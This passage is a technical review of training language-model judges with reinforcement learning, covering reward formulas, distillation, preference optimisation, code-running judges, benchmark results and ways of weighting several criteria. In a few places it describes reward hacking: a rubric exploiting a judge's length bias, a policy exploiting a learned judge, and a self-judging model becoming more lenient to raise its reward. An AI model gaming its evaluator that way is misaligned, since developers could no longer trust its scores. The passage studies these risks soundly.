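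In *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), the judge outputs a number from 1 to 3 for how strongly it prefers the winning response, and a small part of its reward depends on the gap between this number and the labelled strength. At a weight of 0.2, this term raised the 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on RewardBench from 89.5% to 90.5% but slightly lowered the 7-billion-parameter judge's. At 0.5, accuracy fell sharply for both, to 74.8% for the larger judge. The published formula lacks a minus sign, so as printed it rewards larger errors. This is probably a misprint, but training on the printed formula would push a judge towards extreme scores, and Huang and colleagues report seeing that drift in their training runs.

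A program must be able to extract the judge's verdict before it can score it, so many developers also reward or penalise format. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Huang and colleagues deduct 0.5 if the judge doesn't put its reasoning between the required markers. Without this penalty, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 79.4% for the larger judge and from 85.3% to 81.6% for the smaller one. Whitehouse and colleagues found no clear gain from a format reward, and neither did Chen and colleagues, who suggest that their judge had already learned the format from a stronger model's examples.

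That explanation doesn't fit the other two cases. Think-J also started from well-formatted examples but still needed the penalty, while J1 had no such examples and didn't need it. Without it, Think-J's larger judge lost the most accuracy on reasoning questions, falling from 92.0% to 67.3%. The penalty may therefore have mattered because it kept the judge writing out its thinking. Liu, Wang and colleagues train DeepSeek-GRM without a format reward. They instead use a larger KL penalty to keep the judge close to a version that already writes in the right format.

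Xu and colleagues multiply the terms of TIR-Judge's reward instead of adding them:

$$R=R_c\,\big(0.1+0.9\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{format and tool use both correct}]\big)$$

Here $R_c$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and the bracketed indicator is 1 only if both conditions hold. A wrong verdict therefore always earns 0, while a correct verdict earns 1 if both conditions hold and 0.1 otherwise. GRPO can penalise a correct judgment that earns 0.1 almost as heavily as a wrong one. For example, in a group of six flawless correct judgments, one correct judgment whose code crashed and one wrong judgment, the respective advantages are +0.58, −1.61 and −1.85.

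| Judge | Reward for the verdict or score | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| J1 | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | Stricter variant: correct in both orders |
| RM-R1 | 1 if correct, −1 if wrong | None |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 1 if the best response gets the top rating, otherwise −1 | None, but a larger KL penalty |
| Think-J | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | Format penalty, strength of preference |
| TIR-Judge | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | Multiplied by 0.1 if format or tool use fails |
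| DramaChain Bench | Falls with absolute distance from human ratings | Format, defect attribution |

### A composite reward in detail

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge with a more elaborate reward. The authors' company, Gnani.AI, develops language models for English and eight Indian languages. For the preference data, two models answered each prompt, and Google's Gemini Flash marked which answer was better on a seven-point scale. This produced 98,327 labelled pairs in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam. The full training set has 262,834 examples, 72.4% of them from the Indic data. Every pair appears in both orders, so there are about 131,000 different pairs.

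The judge started as Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a model with 26 billion parameters. After its reasoning, it outputs a helpfulness score for each response and a ranking that must favour one of them. If $d_r$ is the error in the ranking and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the errors in the two scores, the reward is

$$R=4\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{correct side}]-1.2\,H_{1.5}(d_r)-0.6\,\big[H_1(d_1)+H_1(d_2)\big]-0.5\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{inconsistent}]$$

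The constant 4 is the reward for picking the right response, and the $H$ terms reward calibration, which here means giving scores close to the labelled ones. The last term penalises a judge whose helpfulness scores and ranking disagree. $H_\delta$ is the Huber loss, which equals $d^2/2$ when the error $d$ is at most $\delta$ in size and $\delta(|d|-\delta/2)$ when it is larger. The loss grows quadratically for small errors but only linearly for large ones, so one badly wrong score doesn't dominate the reward.

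Suppose the judge picks the correct side, its ranking is one step off, and its helpfulness scores are off by 0 and 2 points. The ranking error subtracts 0.6 and the score errors subtract 0.9, which leaves a reward of 2.5. If the judge picks the wrong side, its ranking is three steps off, and its scores are off by 1 and 2 points, the reward is −5.25.

Raj and colleagues clip the reward to between −6 and 4 and give −8 to any judgment without a readable verdict, so a judgment with a readable verdict always scores higher than one without. When they capped the trained judge's judgments at 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 88.3% to 83.7%, because some judgments reached the limit before giving a verdict.

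The calibration terms also help when every sampled judgment in a group picks the same side. This happened in 78% of groups, and a reward for label matching alone would have taught the judge nothing from them. Calibration still produces different rewards within these groups, but standard GRPO would exaggerate the differences by dividing by the standard deviation. If all eight judgments are correct, with four receiving a reward of 3.9 and four 3.7, their advantages would be +1 and −1, the same as in a group with four correct verdicts and four wrong ones. Raj and colleagues subtract the mean but don't divide, so the advantages are only +0.1 and −0.1.

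A final adjustment, calculated over a whole batch, discourages the judge from using some rankings too often. At first, about 33% of the judge's rankings would have had to move to another point on the scale to match the distribution of the labels. This fell to about 8%, with no loss of accuracy. Calibration kept improving after accuracy levelled off, but both were worse after training step 100, so the researchers kept the checkpoint from that step.

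### Fixed labels and learned evaluators

Gemini Flash supplied the judge's training labels before reinforcement learning began, and they stayed fixed throughout. The judge can learn Gemini's mistakes from these labels, but it can't discover new kinds of judgment that Gemini would overrate, because Gemini never receives the judge's output. Nobody has checked the judge's verdicts against the preferences of people who speak these languages.

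Researchers usually call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The name is slightly misleading for judges, since a program can verify that a verdict matches the label but not that the label is right. A fixed label can still come from a learned model. For Think-J, Huang and colleagues suggest training a Bradley-Terry model on any dataset that doesn't record how strong a preference was, and using the difference between the model's scores as the label.

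Training a judge by reinforcement learning is RLHF in the full sense only if a learned model scores the judge's outputs during training. This adds a second model, which the judge can exploit.

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe EvoLM, which improves the written rubric that a frozen judge applies. The training signal is the margin by which the judge, using the rubric, scores the preferred response above the rejected one. A rubric could widen this margin by describing quality better or by exploiting a quirk of the judge. For example, if the preferred responses happen to be longer, the rubric could widen the margin with a vague criterion that the judge tends to apply in favour of long responses.

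Shan and Shao warn of further risks when the rubric and the policy being judged change together. The criteria can drift from their original meaning, and each model's errors can feed into the other's training. A judge trained on fixed labels has a target that can't drift, but it can still learn shortcuts.

### Distillation before reinforcement learning

GRPO can only reinforce judgments that the judge already produces. Many developers therefore begin with distillation, which is supervised training on judgments written by a stronger model.

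Chen and colleagues used about 8,700 such examples for the versions of RM-R1 that they built on ordinary chat models. They showed each labelled pair to a model such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked it to explain why the preferred response was better. RM-R1 learned from these explanations to classify each prompt as a reasoning task or a chat task. It solves a reasoning task itself before comparing the responses, and for a chat task it writes a rubric suited to the question and applies it. They then trained RM-R1 with reinforcement learning, because distilled judges tend to overfit to patterns in their teachers' writing.

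The teacher knew the answer in advance, so its explanation may be a justification rather than a real attempt to judge. Liu, Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem when preparing DeepSeek-GRM. They fine-tuned it on judgments sampled from existing models, keeping only those that agreed with the label and dropping pairs that were too easy. For difficult pairs, they also revealed the answer in the prompt. The resulting judgments sometimes skipped the critique, especially on reasoning tasks. Removing these hinted judgments from the fine-tuning data reduced average benchmark accuracy by 0.8 points, while removing the unhinted ones reduced it by 1.4.

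A small number of well-chosen examples can be enough. Huang and colleagues started with 10,000 preference pairs and kept those that the untrained judge got wrong at least once in three attempts. After removing similar prompts and checking the labels, they had 707 pairs, for which DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning. They then measured the effect of each stage on RewardBench, starting from Llama-3-8B:

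| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68.8% |
| 707 distilled examples | 76.5% |
| GRPO only | 80.8% |
| 707 distilled examples, then GRPO | 84.1% |

Reinforcement learning contributed more than distillation, but combining them worked best. DeepSeek-GRM shows a similar pattern. Reinforcement learning alone raised its average accuracy from 66.1% to 68.7%, and fine-tuning it first on selected judgments brought the final accuracy to 69.9%.

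A stronger teacher isn't always necessary. Xu and colleagues compared two versions of TIR-Judge. The distilled version first learned from about 10,000 judgments by Gemini 2.5 Flash, while TIR-Judge-Zero learned only from its own. After a first round of reinforcement learning, TIR-Judge-Zero sampled four judgments for each prompt, and the researchers kept one that was correct, well formatted and free of code errors, preferring short judgments with few tool calls. They fine-tuned the original model on these, applied reinforcement learning again, and repeated the cycle. With 4 billion parameters, TIR-Judge-Zero scored 76.3% on the pairwise form of the benchmark with known correct answers, and the distilled version 71.3%. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were 75.7% and 73.0%, but the distilled version was slightly ahead on the pointwise form. TIR-Judge-Zero still needed supervised fine-tuning,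 so these results support learning from selected examples and suggest that the judge can write them itself.

*JudgeLRM* (2025) used reinforcement learning alone to train judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Compared with supervised fine-tuning of the same base model, the 7-billion-parameter judge gained most in subjects where many questions require reasoning. In the fitted trend, the gain grows by about 2 points of F1 score, a measure of accuracy, for every 10-point increase in the share of such questions, starting from roughly zero where no question needs reasoning. But Chen and colleagues found that JudgeLRM averaged 64.3% across three benchmarks, compared with 73.9% for the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 built on a Qwen2.5 chat model. The two judges learned from different data, so JudgeLRM's lack of distillation may not explain the gap. These scores also don't measure how skipping distillation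 affects a policy trained against the judge.

### Preference optimisation of judgments

A developer can also improve written judgments without sampling new ones at every step. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* places this method between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the development of judges that write text. The method usually relies on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. For a judge, each pair contains one judgment with the correct verdict and one with the wrong verdict, both about the same two responses.

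Huang and colleagues needed both kinds of judgment for every example, so they trained a second model, the critic, to write reasoning for any verdict it receives. If Think-J reaches the correct verdict, the critic writes an argument for the wrong one. If Think-J is wrong, the critic argues for the correct one. With $j^+$ as the judgment that ends correctly and $j^-$ as the other, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\pi(j^+)-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(j^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(j^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(j^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(j^-)}\right)$$

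The policy $\pi$ is the judge, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its frozen starting point. The first term makes the judge imitate the correct judgment. Dropping it lowered accuracy by 2.0 points with Llama-3-8B and 0.8 with Qwen2.5-7B. The second term is the Bradley-Terry loss again, but it replaces the reward model's score with $\beta$ times the amount by which training has raised a judgment's log-probability.

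GRPO did slightly better than preference optimisation in the same tests, scoring 84.1% against 83.2% with the Llama model and 85.3% against 83.3% with the Qwen model. Repeating the offline method for three rounds made no difference on one dataset and added 1.6 points on another. Huang and colleagues also report that PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that trains an extra model to predict rewards, did far worse than GRPO. However, the PPO results for Qwen match those of ordinary supervised fine-tuning in every category, so one set is probably a copying error. The PPO result for Llama, 73.2%, does not have this problem.

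A second comparison is between J1 and EvalPlanner, an earlier judge that learned from the same synthetic pairs through two rounds of DPO. On a large set of human preferences and questions with known answers, the 8-billion-parameter J1 scored 59.8% and EvalPlanner scored 54.1%. With 70 billion parameters the gap was smaller, 69.6% against 67.9%, and EvalPlanner was half a point ahead on RewardBench. GRPO therefore seems to have a modest advantage over DPO for training judges.

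### Principles and voting

DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles for each prompt and set of responses instead of using a fixed list of criteria. It then critiques every response against those principles and gives the scores.

Liu, Wang and colleagues chose this design after a small experiment with Gemma-2-27B. On a set of difficult chat questions, the model picked the better response 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with principles that had led GPT-4o to the correct answer. Selecting this last group of principles required knowing the correct answers. A judge trained by reinforcement learning does not need the answers when it is used, because it has learned during training which kinds of principles tend to lead to correct scores. When the researchers removed the principles from the finished method, average accuracy fell from 69.9% to 67.5%.

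Different samples from the judge contain different principles, so their scores can be combined by voting. The researchers add the ratings. If three judgments rate response A at 7, 8 and 6, and response B at 7, 7 and 8, B wins by 22 to 21. The first judgment alone would have produced a tie. With 32 judgments, the totals can range from 32 to 320, which allows finer distinctions than a ten-point scale.

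Reinforcement learning helped most when the judge voted over several judgments. With eight votes per pair, average accuracy rose from 69.3% to 70.6%, but with one randomly sampled judgment it rose only from 67.8% to 67.9%. Accuracy also rose by 1.1 points when the judge always chose the most likely next token, so individual judgments had improved somewhat too.

A scalar reward model can also be used to predict whether each written judgment is correct. Counting only the half of the judgments that it scored highest further raised accuracy with 32 votes, from 71.0% to 72.8%. The reward model is not used to train the judge, so the judge does not learn to exploit it.

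### Judges that run code

Language models are poor at some checks that a short program can do perfectly. One of Xu and colleagues' test prompts asks for a letter to a friend, entirely in capitals, with the letter O appearing at least 40 times. Qwen3-8B, the model underlying the larger TIR-Judge, tried to count by reading and found 23 in response A and 20 in response B. Despite its own counts, it then chose B for having more. TIR-Judge wrote a few lines of Python, which counted 58 in A and 60 in B and showed that B contained lower-case text, so it correctly chose A.

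During training, TIR-Judge alternates between reasoning, writing code and reading the results. To earn the tool-use part of its reward, the judge must write code that runs without errors and use code no more than three times. To earn the format part on safety and general helpfulness prompts, it must not use code. Xu and colleagues exclude the code's output from the loss so that the judge learns to write useful code rather than memorise the results.

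Without training, access to a code interpreter barely changed Qwen3-8B's accuracy on pairwise judgments (65.5% to 65.7%) and lowered its accuracy on pointwise ones from 61.1% to 56.7%. After training, its pairwise accuracy was 75.7%. Some of that increase came from reinforcement learning in general, so a text-only judge was also trained on the same data for comparison. The judge with code was better at reasoning and at checking whether a response followed instructions, while the text-only judge was slightly better on chat and safety.

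### One model as judge and policy

The methods so far produce a separate judge, which can then supply rewards for another model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on the model family of the same name, instead describes using the policy itself as the judge. Guided by rubrics, the policy replaces the company's scalar reward models for tasks that a program can't check. Reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judgments.

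DeepSeek gives two reasons for using the same model as policy and judge. The model can apply its full reasoning ability when it scores a response, which is meant to make the scores more robust. It also needs only a small, varied set of human annotations, because it can use its reasoning to generalise from them. Another advantage is that the judge's abilities grow with the policy's, whereas a separate reward model can fall behind.

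The description leaves out most of what another developer would need to assess these claims. It gives no formula for the judge's reward and no figure for the amount of data, and it doesn't compare the method with a scalar reward model under the same conditions. It also doesn't specify whether the current model scores its own responses or a frozen copy does. A model that scores itself could raise its reward by becoming a more lenient judge, unless the training of its judgments corrects this. A model may also fail to notice errors in a response for the same reason it made them. *DeepSeek-V4* is therefore good evidence that a leading developer trusts this kind of judge enough to train with it, but weak evidence about how much of the model's performance is due to the judge.

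## Agreement with human preferences on fixed tests

Researchers usually test a judge on comparisons that it did not see in training, and count how often it picks the response labelled as preferred. *RewardBench* (2024) describes the procedure for scalar reward models. The model scores the preferred and the rejected response separately, and is correct if the preferred one scores higher, so random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The best judges now score well above 90% on RewardBench, which makes them hard to tell apart. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) points out that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the preferred answer often puts the final result in a box while the rejected one puts it after "# Answer", so a judge can choose correctly from the format alone.

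### What each benchmark measures

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made the task harder by giving the judge one good response and three bad ones. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so a judge is less likely to have trained on them. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original. The other common benchmarks test different abilities:

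| Benchmark | What the judge has to do | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Find the one good response among four, for factuality, exact instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic | 25% |
| RM-Bench | Pick the better content when style favours the right response, neither response or the wrong one | 50% |
| JudgeBench | Pick the correct one of two GPT-4o responses to difficult questions | 50%, or 25% if it must be right in both orders |
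| PPE Preference | Predict which of two chatbot answers a user voted for | 50% |
| PPE Correctness | Pick the correct one of two responses to questions with checkable answers | 50% |

RewardBench 2 has a sixth part, Ties, with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A judge should score every correct colour above every wrong answer without strongly preferring one correct colour to another. This part has its own scoring rule, so the 25% doesn't apply to it.

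PPE Preference is the only benchmark in the table that directly measures agreement with people's choices. The others mostly test whether a judge can recognise a correct, safe or relevant response. Scores on PPE Preference are lower, partly because individual users' votes are noisy.

JudgeBench scores are easy to misread because the chance level depends on the type of judge. Whitehouse and colleagues count a verdict only if the judge is right in both orders of the two responses. The 8-billion-parameter J1 scored 42.0% on this measure, well above the 25% expected from independent guesses. Order can't affect a scalar model's verdict, so its chance level is 50%. Because JudgeBench is small, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about four points either way.

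### Comparing judges built on the same model

In RM-Bench's hard subset, the wrong response has the more elaborate style. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a score of 46.6% for the original 8-billion-parameter Skywork scalar model, slightly worse than guessing. *R3* (2025) reports 67.3% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model prompted to judge by comparing the responses.

These two results don't show that reasoning judges are better than scalar ones, because DeepSeek-R1 also differs in having 671 billion parameters, different training data and access to both responses at once. It wasn't trained specifically as a judge, so its score can't measure the effect of training a judge by reinforcement learning. The score is also uncertain. On the whole of RM-Bench, *R3* reports 78.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and Whitehouse and colleagues report 88.6%, a difference that probably comes from the prompts or the test set-up.

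A score on the hard subset alone can also be misleading. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, scored 69.4% there but only 57.5% on the easy subset, where the right response is the more elaborately styled one. It seems to prefer plain answers, which raises its score on the hard subset without showing that it can judge which answer is correct.

Comparing judges that started from the same model is more informative. The *R3* judges learned from about 14,000 written judgments by supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge to list the differences between two responses before choosing one, using 50,000 written judgments for fine-tuning and then 5,000 comparisons for GRPO. Guessing would score 50% in both results columns below.

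| Starting model | Judge | Training examples | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompted only | None | 69.5% | 54.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Early Skywork, scalar (revised version) | About 80,000 | 93.1% | 64.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | J1, RL-trained | 22,000 | 85.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar | 26 million | 96.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted only | None | 82.7% | 72.4% |
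| Qwen3-8B | R3, reasoning but no RL | About 14,000 | 88.8% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | RIGHTDIFF, RL-trained | 55,000 | 86.1% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar | 26 million | 93.7% | 82.6% |

Among models trained on tens of thousands of examples, whether scalar reward models or RL-trained judges score higher depends on the benchmark. The early Skywork scalar model beats the RL-trained judge J1 by 7 points on RewardBench but loses to it by 9 on RM-Bench, where style is less helpful for identifying the better response. The scalar model trained on 26 million pairs leads on both benchmarks. The table includes no RL-trained judge with that much data, so it doesn't show which approach would score higher with equal data at that scale. *RIGHTDIFF* reports that its judge surpasses all open-source reward models, but its comparison omits Skywork-Reward-V2.

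Scores also depend on the starting model. Training on the same 26 million pairs gave a score of 92.8% with Llama and 82.6% with Qwen3, a larger gap than between the scalar and RL-trained judges built on Qwen3. In another example, the RL-trained judge in *ReasonGRM* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) started from QwQ-32B, which already scored 90.4% on RewardBench when prompted to judge. Two rounds of reinforcement learning, with fine-tuning in between, raised this to 92.3%.

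Reasoning seems to contribute more to accuracy than reinforcement learning does. In *R3*, removing the reasoning from a 14-billion-parameter judge's training examples lowered its RM-Bench score from 83.5% to 71.2%. The *R3* judges, trained without reinforcement learning, also scored higher on RM-Bench than the RL-trained RM-R1 judges built on the same models, with 75.2% against 70.2% at 7 billion parameters and 82.4% against 81.5% at 14 billion. On RewardBench, they tied at 7 billion and RM-R1 was slightly ahead at 14 billion. The training data differed, so these results show only that a judge can reach this level without reinforcement learning.

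DeepSeek's comparison of a scalar judge and an RL-trained judge is the closest to a controlled one. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained both at 27 billion parameters, and Whitehouse and colleagues list 237,000 preference pairs for each. The scalar model did better on PPE, scoring 68.3% against 64.7% on users' preferences and 66.7% against 59.8% on correctness. DeepSeek-GRM, the RL-trained judge, did better on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, by 69.0% to 57.9%. RMB mixes pairs with longer lists of responses, so guessing would score below 50%. Averaged across these tests and RewardBench, DeepSeek-GRM was 1.3 points ahead. The comparison isn't quite equal, because DeepSeek-GRM also had a fine-tuning stage with more than a million examples.

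The controlled experiments described earlier also gave mixed results. RL-trained judges led consistently in Raychev and colleagues' tests, but the gap was narrower after fine-tuning in Liu, Yu and colleagues' tests.

### The highest scores

Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama-3.1-8B, still has some of the highest scores among public judges. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report 77.3% on PPE Preference and 83.4% on PPE Correctness, compared with 66.3% and 72.9% for the 70-billion-parameter J1. On RM-Bench, it scores 92.8%, compared with 86.3% for the ReasonGRM judge and 85.9% for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning judge in *Think Twice* (2025). The experimental version, which also used relabelled pairs, reached 96.0%. Training on benchmark prompts could inflate such scores. However, most prompts in RewardBench 2 were new, and the standard version also leads Malik and colleagues' list for that benchmark,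 with 84.1%.

Reasoning models do better on JudgeBench. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 80.0%, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.2% with only a prompt. Raj and colleagues' RL-trained judge, built on a newer model, reached 88.3%. Skywork's model scored higher than o3-mini on knowledge questions (76.6% to 67.5%) but lower on reasoning questions (75.5% to 89.8%). Being able to work through a problem helps a judge more when the correct answer depends on several steps than when it depends on knowing a fact.

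### What labels from the field contribute

High scores on general benchmarks may not carry over to a specialised field. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in the researchers' own papers. More than 5,000 scientists supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. The team then paired hypotheses rated by the same scientist and held out 5,000 pairs for testing. Guessing would again score 50%.

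| Judge | Feasibility | Probability of being true | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, rating each hypothesis | 36% | 43% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, comparing the pair | 58% | 60% | 53% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, rating each hypothesis | 41% | 55% | 43% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing the pair | 59% | 61% | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | 53% | 55% | 49% |
| Scalar model trained on the scientists' ratings | 57–66% | 64–68% | 62–63% |

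The last row gives the range across biology, chemistry, medicine and social science. For rough comparison, Bao and colleagues found that independent reviewers of conference papers agreed 61.0% of the time on which of two submissions was better.

Gemini's scores below 50% probably reflect ties rather than a preference for bad hypotheses. It gave nearly every hypothesis a similar, fairly high rating, so many pairs tied, and a tie counts as an error because it can't match the scientist's choice. When Gemini compared the hypotheses directly, it scored above chance on all three criteria. But the direct comparisons were also unreliable, because the language models' preferences changed when the researchers reworded the same question.

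Training on the scientists' ratings improved scores substantially. The new model and Skywork-Reward-V2 are both scalar models with a Bradley-Terry loss, but Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on 26 million general preference pairs and scored near chance. Some of the improvement may come from the new model's larger size (14 billion parameters against 8 billion).

The models seem to learn the criterion the scientists rated, not a general sense of what makes a good hypothesis. Models trained only on novelty ratings scored between 41% and 49% on feasibility. Bao and colleagues didn't train a reasoning judge on the same ratings, so their results support collecting labels from the field but don't show whether scalar models are better than RL-trained ones.

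### Whether accuracy predicts usefulness

A benchmark can predict how well a judge will choose among finished responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven sets of tasks. The average quality of the chosen responses correlated at 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores.

The benchmark was much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% on RewardBench 2 produced policies of similar quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results because they had started from a different model than the policy or had trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the training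 recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the finished model.

Even best-of-N can go badly with a judge that looks accurate. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested GPT-5 as a judge, using scores from 0 to 100 for four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a moderate overall correlation with the reference scores, but the correlation among responses to the same prompt was only 0.27. GPT-5 picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

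One cause was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, which produced many ties. In a separate test with 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare the responses directly reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. The share of the possible improvement that it captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, although 500 very easy pairs inflated both figures. GPT-5 could therefore distinguish between many responses that it had scored equally. A scalar reward model rarely produces ties because its output is continuous.

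Ties also matter when a judge supplies rewards for GRPO. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* by having judges check responses to medical and scientific questions against a rubric, a written list of criteria. For each criterion, the judge gave either a true/false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. The researchers combined these into a reward and used it to train two small policies, sampling eight responses per question. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained policies. The researchers measured the judges' accuracy by comparing their verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models.

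With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate than true/false verdicts in all four settings, but they produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings also reduced the share of tied rewards for both judges and both policies. If six of eight responses receive the same reward and the other two receive different ones, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, but GRPO can still learn from the group. It cannot learn from a group in which all eight rewards are equal, and ratings made such groups less common in seven of eight settings.

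Fewer ties didn't help when the judge was weaker. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ratings were more accurate than true/false verdicts in three settings, but they produced the better policy in only three of eight comparisons. A weak judge may give two responses different ratings without rating the better one higher.

The effects were small even with the stronger judge. Most of the improvements in the policies' scores were below 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest was 0.032. Zhang and colleagues used prompted judges, so the experiment doesn't compare scalar models with RL-trained judges. But it shows that changing only the form of a judge's verdict can make its accuracy and the resulting policy's performance move in opposite directions.

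## Weighting several criteria in one verdict

Suppose a judge scores two responses on helpfulness and safety, each from 0 to 1. Response A gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, while response B gets 0.6 and 0.8. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, A wins by 0.75 to 0.66. With the weights reversed, B wins by 0.74 to 0.55. The verdict flips when the weight on helpfulness crosses 0.57.

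Judges often seem to disagree because they weight criteria differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges picked different winners overall, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For one pair of home-workout answers, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over which was better, but all 19 found answer B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent reply on insight found answer A more insightful.

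The 85.9% figure excludes two judges with severe position bias, and every comparison in which a judge changed its answer when the order of the responses changed. Agreement was also much lower on some of the most important attributes. When judges picked different winners, they agreed on harmfulness 91.5% of the time but on factual accuracy only 64.2%. Different weights therefore explain disagreements about emphasis better than they explain disagreements about facts.

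### Fixed weights

The simplest method multiplies each score $s_k$ by a weight $w_k$ that the developer chooses in advance, and adds the results:

$$R=\sum_k w_k s_k$$

Rubrics often use a version of this with yes/no criteria. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds the weights of all the criteria a response meets, with negative weights for faults, and divides by the highest possible total. If a rubric lists two good qualities worth 5 and 3 and a fault worth −4, a response with the first quality and the fault scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125.

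Fixed weights are easy to read, but they don't show how much each criterion influences the total. If helpfulness scores range from 0 to 1 and safety scores only from 0.7 to 0.8, then with equal weights of 0.5, helpfulness can change the total by up to 0.5 and safety by at most 0.05.

A weighted sum also can't select some reasonable compromises. Suppose a response C scores 0.74 for helpfulness and 0.58 for safety. It is safer than A and more helpful than B, but either A or B has a higher total whatever the weights. A rule such as "pick the most helpful response with a safety score of at least 0.5" would choose C. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same geometric argument about training a policy with fixed weights.

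Listing the criteria in a judge's prompt doesn't ensure that the judge weights them as intended either. Cao and colleagues gave four judges a rubric of six criteria chosen to suit each dataset. All four became more accurate, but the weights that best described the smallest judge's verdicts moved further from the target weights.

### Weights learned from labels

A developer with labelled examples can fit the weights instead of choosing them. Cao and colleagues kept each judge and its attribute comparisons unchanged and fitted the formula

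$$P(\text{A is better})=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_k w_k d_k\Big)$$

Here $d_k$ records which response has more of attribute $k$, and $b$ is a constant. Average agreement with the reference labels on held-out pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Some of this gain came from RM-Bench, whose deliberate style differences make the labels easy to predict from the attributes; without it, the gain was 3.99 points. With 256 labels per dataset, fitting weights worked better than fine-tuning on all four judges tested, but with all the labels, fine-tuning worked better on three of them.

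A related project combined the scores of ten judges. Faustino described the first version in a forum post after a 48-hour hackathon. The team took 10,000 prompts with one response each from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated model responses. Ten prompted language models scored every response from 0 to 4, each using a rubric for one quality, such as conciseness or harmlessness. The labels came from Llama-3.1-405B rather than human raters. For each response, it played a persona chosen at random from eight and gave a score that matched the persona's tastes.

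The team then trained an aggregator, a small model $f_\theta$ that predicts the label $y_i$ from the ten scores, by minimising the squared error:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_\theta(s_{i1},\dots,s_{i10})-y_i\big)^2$$

The two aggregators tested were an additive model and a neural network with 16 hidden units. The additive model fits a smooth curve to each of the ten judges' scores and adds the results, so a rise from 1 to 2 can count for more than a rise from 3 to 4. The neural network can also represent interactions between criteria, such as helpfulness counting only when a response is safe.

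In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) repeated the work with 2,000 responses and 14 personas. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions explain. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average label.

| Method of combining scores | Forum post | Later paper |
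|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.57 | 0.578 |
| Additive model | 0.56 | 0.575 |
| Linear regression | Not reported | 0.544 |
| Mean of the ten judges | 0.24 | 0.498 |
| Best single judge | Not reported | 0.353 |

The results for the learned aggregators hold up in the later paper, but their lead over the plain mean shrinks from 0.33 to 0.08. The paper rescaled the mean to the labels' 0–10 range, whereas the post doesn't mention rescaling. The data and personas also changed, so the cause of the smaller lead is uncertain.

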